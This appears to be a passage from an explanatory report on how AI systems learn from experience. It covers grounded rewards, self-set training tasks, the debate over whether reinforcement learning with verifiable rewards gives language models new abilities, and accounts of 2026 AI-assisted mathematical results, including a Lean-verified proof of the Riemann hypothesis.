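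In 2025, they wrote that AI developers had used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon would. They also argued that even an endless supply would have limits, because human data doesn't include theorems that nobody has proved or materials that nobody has made. A model can combine what different people wrote, but it can't learn from old text how an untried alloy behaves under load if nothing in the text implies the answer.

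Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of relying on human thought by imagining a system trained 5,000 years ago on the best reasoning of its day. It might have explained physical events by spirits, while one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, but a system that only copies their reasoning cannot do the same. Silver and Sutton say that without contact with the world, such a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

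Silver and Sutton make a similar point about human ratings, which people give before anyone has acted on the answer. If the model proposes an experiment that is better than it looks, the expert marks it down, and training makes such proposals rarer. They call the resulting ceiling impenetrable, which seems too strong as a claim about performance, because people can often recognise an answer that they could not have produced. A reader may see at once that a rewritten paragraph is clearer than her own. Ratings still limit the model to what raters can recognise as good, but that can be well above what they can do themselves.

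The essay proposes grounded rewards as the remedy, and these may still involve people. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and judges that the cake will taste good gives a prejudgement. Other examples are exam results for a language tutor, measured tensile strength for a system that designs materials, and carbon dioxide levels for one that works on climate change.

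They also want AI systems to operate in what they call streams of experience. A typical conversation with a chatbot is short, and little carries over from one to the next. A system in a stream would act and observe for months or years, adapting as it went. It could accept a poor result now for a better one later. A health assistant, for example, might track someone's sleep and exercise for months and find that a routine that felt unpleasant in the first week had helped by the tenth.

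### When there is no agreed score

One objection is that most worthwhile goals have no agreed score. A game of Go ends with a winner, but people disagree about what makes a good education, and a school that maximised only exam results would probably not provide one. Silver and Sutton themselves raise a version of this objection, that a system pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like a general assistant that people can direct to whatever they want.

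They propose letting users adjust the reward. A second neural network would combine what the user says and what the system observes into a single number. For someone who asks to get fitter, the number might depend on resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The system would learn by trial and error to raise that number, while the user's reports of how satisfied they were would change how it was calculated. If the steps went up but the user was exhausted, the network could learn to give more weight to sleep. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning that needs no human input.

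This answer is reasonable for goals whose results a person can notice and judge fairly soon. It works less well for a new constitution or an economic policy, where the results take decades and the people affected may never agree on whether they were good. It also reintroduces human judgement, because the user judges outcomes instead of proposals. That is an improvement, but a user can be wrong about outcomes too, and a system might learn to raise the measured number without serving the purpose behind it.

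Silver and Sutton accept that time is a further limit. A drug designed with AI still needs lengthy trials. They present this as a possible safety benefit, because it could slow down AI that improves itself. But it also means that in medicine and much of science, experience will accumulate far more slowly than it did in AlphaZero's games. Silver has not softened the main claim. The blogger rustj notes in *The Shape of the Ask* that Silver restated it in an April 2026 interview with *Wired*.

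### Models that set their own tasks

Some tasks fall between board games and the open world, and a computer can both generate and check them. By setting itself such problems, a language model might get something like the advantage of self-play, where the opponent gets stronger as the player does.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Absolute Zero*, with one model that both set and solved short programming tasks. In some tasks, the solver saw a program and an input and had to give the output. In others, it saw a program and an output and had to find an input that would produce that output. In the rest, it saw several inputs and their outputs and had to write the program. A computer ran the code to check that each task made sense and that each answer was right.

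The model received no reward for setting a task that it always solved or always failed. For any other task, the reward was 1 minus the model's success rate, so a task it solved one time in four earned 0.75. This pushed the model toward tasks that were hard but still possible. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.2 percentage points across tests of mathematics and programming, although it had trained on no tasks written by people. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, so larger models benefited more.

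The name is a little misleading, because all of these models had already been pretrained on human text and code. The tasks they set themselves replaced only the human exercises. The improvement was also in subjects where running the code shows whether an answer is correct.

The method is less reliable without such a check. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model write mathematics questions and another answer them, then trained the second copy as if its most common answers were correct. The models improved at first, but as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from 79 to 63 per cent. As in the chess example, voting can't remove a shared mistake. Self-set tasks can take a model much further when something outside it checks the answers.

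### Learning after release

A streaming system like the one Silver and Sutton describe would have to keep learning while people use it. Most language models don't do this in any lasting way. Developers fix the parameters before release and don't change them until they train the model again. What a model picks up in a conversation stays in the text of that conversation, or in notes that a program saves and shows it later.

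A neural network that trains only on new data can lose skills it learned earlier, a problem researchers call forgetting. The network stores many skills in the same parameters, so adjusting them to fit the new data can overwrite the old skills. Developers can avoid this by mixing in the old data and retraining on everything, but that is expensive and becomes more so each year. AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly without forgetting, but it was learning one game whose rules never changed.

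Researchers have made progress on narrower problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that help the engineering company Bosch decide when its machines need maintenance. The factory data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and the models had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production, even though keeping all the old sensor data was impractical. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included further training on the new data alone. The result is useful in a real factory, but predicting maintenance is a far smaller task than keeping a general language model up to date on everything its users do.

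Sutton thinks the general problem is solvable. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In an interview for *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he called forgetting "totally curable" and said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need correcting. If they are right, training on data from a simulator can't replace learning on the job, and no system will ever finish learning, however capable it becomes.

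Silver has gone further in the same direction. In January 2026 he left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London (Fortune, 2026). In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round of any European start-up, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Google Cloud became its computing supplier in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September six more cofounders had joined, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II.

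Investors in Ineffable Intelligence describe its goal as a "superlearner". Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. The funding shows that investors have confidence in Silver, not that the company has produced results. The plan is also bolder than the essay Silver wrote with Sutton, because the essay's main example, AlphaProof, started from a hundred thousand human proofs. A superlearner would have to learn without human examples, in a world where it isn't given the rules.

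## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Developers also train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. This training greatly raises their scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what the models gain from it. Some think it teaches them to solve problems they couldn't solve before, as self-play did for Go programs. Others think the models could already solve these problems occasionally, and that training only makes those rare successes common.

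Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts from a base model, here the model as it was before this training. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a verifier scores each one 1 or 0. In a popular version, attempts that score above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

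### Pass@k and the capability boundary

A test that allows one attempt per problem can't settle the dispute, because a higher score could come from new abilities or from greater reliability. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

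Suppose a model solves a geometry problem in 2 per cent of its attempts. The chance that it solves the problem at least once in 256 attempts, called pass@256, is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4 per cent. If training raises the chance of success in a single attempt (pass@1) to 60 per cent, pass@256 hardly changes. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks for one answer, even though the original model could already solve the problem. If pass@1 is zero, however, pass@k is zero for every k. No attempt earns a reward, so training has no successes to make more common.

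The capability boundary is the set of problems a model can solve at least once, given a very large number of attempts. Training extends the boundary when it raises the model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from zero. A problem whose chance rises from 2 to 60 per cent was already inside the boundary.

In practice, experiments stop at a few hundred attempts, so a problem that looks impossible may only be hard. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time still has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. But a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would produce almost any answer. The boundary is therefore only informative if k is a practical number of attempts.

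### The evidence that training only improves reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem. With more attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

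The range of problems the models could solve also shrank as training went on. Over 450 training steps, one model's success rate on a test of olympiad-level problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent with one attempt per problem, but fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent with 256 attempts. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23 at least once, while another trained version of it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the number solved fell from 23 before training to 20 after it, and only one of the 20 had not been solved before training.

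With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school-level problems they checked and for 5 of the 6 competition problems, though six is a small sample. A program almost never passes every test by luck, so guessing can't explain the programming results.

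The researchers think pretraining both makes this kind of learning possible and limits it. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model that started at random would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining steers its attempts toward sensible solutions. But attempts that stray far from what it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back toward familiar methods. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the boundary, as expected, since those solutions came from outside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports this side of the dispute, finding that reinforcement learning changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

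Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model bounds the trained one is slightly stronger than their data support. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 on the olympiad-level test, and all six did on an easier test. The differences were about a point or less, so the base and trained models are better described as tied.

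Even if the claim is right, reinforcement learning is limited by what the base model can already produce, not by what humans know. A base model might, once in ten thousand attempts, produce a proof that nobody has written before. A verifier could identify that proof, and training could make the model use its method reliably. People would then learn something new from the model, even though it had gained no new ability by this measure.

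### When every attempt fails

Some researchers think the experiments were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) relays the argument that training often stops after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new methods. The best-known result on this side comes from the 2025 paper *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that longer, carefully controlled training can expand a model's reasoning boundary.

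The chip company NVIDIA described similar training in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), whose contributors include the *ProRL* researchers. They trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 hours of processor time. Its average score rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from fixing the format of the answers, which the original model had been getting wrong. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The paper gives average scores rather than pass@k at large k, so it shows that long training works well but not that the model can now solve problems the original couldn't solve in many attempts.

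A model can also learn from problems it has never solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gave a model with 4 billion parameters tasks on which every attempt had failed. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests each answer passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the tasks. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, they would have seen only failure. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but the method needed a reward for partial success, which many problems don't offer.

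Penalizing wrong answers can also help. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, scored a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, so a model could learn from a problem even when all eight of its attempts failed, by making those answers less likely. When they updated a model only on such problems, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

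Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find those near the limit of its ability. They chose 20 of these, trained the model on solutions written by a teacher, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. In 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed every attempt at a test problem, the trained model solved it. The totals also imply that in 38 cases the trained model failed every attempt at a problem the base model had solved.

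The teacher's solutions brought in methods from outside, so this result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Some of the starting scores also look oddly low. One base model that had already learned from a strong reasoning system solved none of the 2024 competition problems on its first attempt, and only 16.7 per cent when given 256 attempts at each. If the test conditions kept the base models from showing their full ability, some of the gain may be ability they already had.

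### Small improvements that multiply

A model can also come to solve problems it never practised by getting better at their parts. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it gets all five right about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it gets all five right about 17 per cent of the time. Making each step a little over twice as reliable therefore makes a full solution about 70 times as likely.

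In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four invented systems of algebra, so that models couldn't rely on memory. In one, the model had to add up moves forward and back along a line, with the distances written in a letter code. The researchers trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. A base model had failed some of the problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6 per cent of these at least once in eight attempts, and its average success rate on the ones it solved was about 60 per cent.

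Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, and for someone using the model it is one, but it may not meet the strict definition. In their five-step example, the chance of success starts just above zero, and a model with that chance would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27 per cent of the time. The two sides may therefore agree about what happened inside the model and disagree only about whether to call it a new ability.

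The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, though Qwen models mostly did not have this problem.

### Questions that need several searches

Most of these experiments use problems that a model answers in one go, whereas an AI agent can take an action, look at the result and decide what to do next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for agents called PASS@(k,T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent must first look up who directed the film and then look up that person's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't do the second lookup, no matter how many attempts it makes.

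Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and the other imitated expert search sequences. They then tested the models on 100 questions of each kind and counted how many they solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times on questions that allowed searching.

| Type of question | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
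|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five chained-search questions that the base model could not, and could no longer solve one that the base model could. After imitation training, it gained three and lost seven. With a single attempt per question, the base model scored slightly higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning, at 36.3 per cent to 33.5. With more attempts, the reinforcement learning model moved ahead and its lead grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

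These differences are very small. If each of the six questions whose results changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split of five to one or wider would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The mathematics results are another reason for caution, because the imitation model gained five problems there although its training contained no mathematics. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. Nine chained questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, a split that chance would produce about 2 per cent of the time.

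The two methods also changed the model's behaviour in different ways. In 64 attempts at a chained question, the base model tried about 40 different sequences of searches on average. It tried about 45 after reinforcement learning, but only 15 after imitation. Some questions probably needed one of the approaches the model lost by copying an expert. Zhai and colleagues describe the effect of reinforcement learning as "reweighting", meaning that it favoured the more successful of the strategies the base model already had. So even though they report a larger boundary, they do not claim that the model invented new strategies.

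### Why the boundary can shrink

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how rewarding correct answers can make some problems unsolvable for a model, because a rare correct method can disappear before it earns a reward. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model's answers more uniform, so the rare method can become too unlikely to appear.

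Zhou's remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on any problem that the base model failed in all eight attempts. On the same olympiad-level test that Yue and colleagues used, this raised pass@256 to 73.0 per cent, compared with 69.1 for the base model and 68.3 after ordinary training. The arithmetic behind Zhou's explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is weaker. Zhou's scores for the base model and one of the ordinary training runs are identical to Yue and colleagues' at both k = 1 and k = 256, so it isn't clear that they are an independent confirmation. The counts of lost problems are also hard to reconcile, since one table gives about 201 overall and another gives about 654 among borderline problems alone.

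Training for too long on problems the model can already solve makes the loss worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100 per cent, so further practice on it can't extend the boundary. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Because a model can gain new abilities while its total falls, Yue and colleagues' totals don't rule them out.

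*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of trade-off to explain why earlier studies disagreed. The researchers first trained a small network to recognise images, with some categories common in the data and others rare, then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare categories raised pass@k at first, but it fell again as the network gradually forgot the common ones. A network that started reinforcement learning from random parameters did not lose coverage in this way.

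They argue that language models behave similarly. In school and competition mathematics, where base models are already good, forgetting can outweigh what a model learns from hard problems. On unfamiliar puzzles, a model has little to forget, so prolonged training produces a clear gain. This fits both the losses that Yue and colleagues found and the gains from prolonged training.

### What small models can show about frontier systems

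Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and many used models from the same family, Qwen, so the experiments are less independent than they may appear. Researchers choose small open models because they can afford to train them and compare each one with its base model. Outsiders generally can't make this comparison for the strongest commercial systems because the companies don't release the base models.

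The mechanisms should carry over to larger systems. A model of any size learns nothing from a group of identical rewards under the popular training rule, and long chains of steps become much more reliable when each step improves. The boundary between problems a model can and cannot learn to solve is less likely to stay in the same place, because a stronger base model can sometimes solve many problems on which a small one always fails, so it has more successes to learn from.

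More computing power also makes rare successes easier to find. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, eight attempts have a 0.8 per cent chance of including a success, while a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance. Once training makes that solution reliable, the model can use it as a step in a harder problem and may then solve that too. Frontier developers can repeat this process far more often than a university group can. But their models could also lose rare methods faster if the developers use the extra computing power on problems the models already solve.

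Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. The small-model studies therefore don't show that frontier systems are limited to what their base models can do, but they do give good reason to doubt that a higher test score always means a new ability. Problems that no person had solved are a more direct test of what frontier systems can do.

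## What has AI discovered that no person knew?

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and one that had been open for 167 years. Nobody had written down the solutions for a model to learn. Two of the results have fairly detailed accounts of what the people and the models each contributed.

### How AI systems search for new results

Researchers usually run many AI agents at once. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, tried a very simple version of this. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, relevant papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and the agents confirmed results by formal proof or computation where they could. Within weeks they had worked through five areas of optimisation theory and physical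 science and produced more results than the two researchers could review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but said some of the rest might be wrong or already known.

Making many attempts raises the chance of producing a good idea, for the same reason that pass@k rises with k, but a person or program still has to identify the idea that works. If one idea in a thousand is good, a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the bad ones lets through about ten bad ideas for every good one. A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, which is probably a major reason so many of the year's discoveries were in mathematics.

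Agents can also do better than independent attempts by building on each other's partial results. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises a large search organised by OpenAI, in which groups of agents worked on different variants of a problem about fluids. One group's solution for a simpler set of equations went back into the search, and a coding agent called Codex combined insights from different groups.

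Searching this way works better for disproving a general claim than for proving one, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof has to cover every case. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture on 20 May was the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The conjecture set a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it.

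Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought no person should get credit for the solution itself, although he pointed out that the model had used difficult mathematics made by people. In August he observed that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes his explanation that the models know a great deal and can explore many paths that people would dismiss as unlikely to work.

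### Two thirds of the zeros

A result that Anthropic, another AI company, published that same month was not a counterexample. It concerned the Riemann zeta function, which starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and study its zeros, the values of s at which it equals zero. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that this real part is always 1/2, which would put all these other zeros on one vertical line, called the critical line.

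The position of the zeros determines how far the prime numbers stray from their expected pattern. In an estimate of the number of primes up to x, a zero with real part β adds an error that grows roughly like x to the power β. When x is one trillion, that is about a million if β is 1/2, but about 63 billion if β is 0.9. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible control over these errors.

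Mathematicians couldn't prove the hypothesis for every zero, so they worked out what share they could prove were on the line. Norman Levinson proved it for at least a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey for at least two fifths in 1989. The record had been about 42 per cent since 2020.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas and that none worked. When Sumner told it to have more faith in itself, it replied that confidence was not the problem. Claude's later paper, *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), reports that 106 ideas had survived its first reviews. These only restated known theorems, replaced the hypothesis with an equivalent statement, checked a finite number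 of cases or had almost no content.

The model tried again anyway, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. It began with 23, each taking a different approach. Every copy had to write out its reasoning and name the first step it couldn't justify. It also had to test its method on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. A method that also seems to prove the hypothesis for those functions must contain a mistake.

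None of the copies proved the hypothesis. But one, labelled E2, studied a matrix (a square table of numbers) that it could describe through either the zeros or the primes. E2 first tried to find a limit on how many of the matrix's characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, could be negative. That led nowhere, but it then found that counting the positive ones was more useful.

Suppose the matrix covers 100 zeros. A calculation from the primes shows that its eigenvalues add up to about 100 and their squares to about 133. By a standard inequality, at least 100²/133, or 75, of the eigenvalues must be positive. Each zero on the critical line can account for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair can also account for at most one. With 40 zeros on the line and 30 pairs off it, there could be at most 70 positive eigenvalues, which is too few.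 With 50 on the line and 25 pairs off it, there could be 75, which is just enough. So at least half of the zeros must lie on the line.

The coordinating model judged that the argument was probably wrong, because it was short and would beat a record that had taken mathematicians 80 years to build. It sent the argument to three copies of itself, which each checked for a different kind of error without access to the others' work and found none. Another copy rederived the key calculation without access to the original, and others searched 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published the result.

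Sumner then asked whether the share could go higher. A fresh copy of the model found a stronger inequality, which raised the share from a half to two thirds, and a better choice of test functions raised it to 67.2 per cent. After ten rounds of review, the model concluded that checking the work further itself would add nothing and that a human specialist should review it.

Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the argument, and outside experts Conrey and Daniel Goldston examined the paper. Claude also wrote a formal proof with another employee. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a later proof by a different method reached the same figures.

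Sumner contributed persistence and one good question but no mathematics, so this is a clear case of a model finding something nobody knew. The result still depended heavily on earlier human work. Goldston and a colleague had described in print the exact obstacle the argument removes, and Claude credits them and two others with every ingredient from analysis. The model contributed the observation that their sum could be read as a statement about matrices, and the inequalities that made this useful. This goes beyond combining two known facts, as in the example of the oil and the rare disease, because the argument connecting the pieces was also new.

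The result was not a step towards the full hypothesis. The paper shows that no argument of this kind, using the same information, can get beyond about 68.2 per cent for zeros that occur only once. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly called the result significant progress on a related problem. Claude and Alpöge settled the full hypothesis a little over three months later.

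### Navier–Stokes and the October release

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion pieces of text, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude had used in August.

The source of the ideas is harder to establish. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach by hand. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent about a year extending it with help from Claude and Codex, and they posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster questioned whether their private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work, and OpenAI said its investigation had ruled this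 out. Either way, by Gamburd's account, the machine assembled its strategy from a research programme that people had developed. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to Williams. OpenAI's model also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. Human experts had already worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared on 19 October.

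### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof also covers a generalised version for related functions that describe, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. He posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of code in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, but no ordinary paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) explains that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. The AI's draft ran to 250,000 pages, according to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026).

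The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. Differentiating the polynomial reveals the number of repeats, called the multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so the method is hard to apply to the original hypothesis.

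Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who did what. Alpöge set out to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude amazed him tens of times, for example by suggesting how long a chain of "theta lifts" should be. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and the argument uses a chain of them in place of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X links, which is 1,000 links when X is a million.

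This description alone did not convince specialists. One told Quanta Magazine that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Quanta Magazine also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, when a non-mathematician prompted it, and later succeeded when a number theorist did, but expertise may not explain the difference. The model may have improved in between. Alpöge's timeline of the work, which ends on 16 November, also begins with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October. An expert using the August model without that result might also have failed.

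Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so only the proof was new. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to proving it. Months earlier, he had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, with other mathematicians. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Cutts estimates that one person would need more than 13 working years just to read the code. Lean makes that unnecessary, because a fairly simple program called a kernel can check every step against the rules of logic. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) lists the main ways such a check can still mislead people. The formal statement may not say what mathematicians mean by it, the code may bypass the kernel, or the kernel or other software may have a bug.

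The statement was the easiest of these to settle. Alpöge's proof uses the version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and number theorists had vetted that version before the proof existed. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly that statement. It certified the proof as correct on 21 November.

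Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked whether the code bypassed Lean's kernel. He compiled all 175,187 files and searched them for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran a second, independently written kernel on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the result, and it found no errors.

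That second kernel helps rule out a fault in the first. Other people ran several more, written in different programming languages, and two of those come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. For the theorem to be wrong, all these programs would have to miss the same error.

One critic, Nielsen, argued that the proof was empty. A condition in it that is supposed to describe some geometry is defined as "true", so it always holds, and Nielsen concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. Schiller spent 52 hours of computing time rebuilding the code, then traced everything the theorem depends on. Schiller found the empty condition but no step that takes any information from it. A proof that 2 + 3 = 5 is still valid if someone adds a line saying that true is true. Schiller's finding answers Nielsen's objection, though it doesn't explain how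 the proof works.

Most of the code turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1 per cent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it.

### Problems chosen in advance

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a formal proof in Lean.

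Announcements like these are weak evidence of how often AI fails, because companies choose which results to publish. Anthropic did disclose the 650 failed ideas, but nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems their models have tried and failed to solve.

First Proof is a better test of this. Mathematicians set problems from their own research and keep the solutions unpublished until the test is over, so a model can't have read them. They also choose the problems beforehand, so failures are counted as well as successes. In the second batch, models produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems.

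Seven out of ten is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. The people who set the problems also knew the answers, so the passing solutions were not discoveries in the sense that the August result was. But the passing solutions do show that AI's success at research mathematics is not limited to a few problems that companies picked because they suited AI.

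### A broken signature scheme

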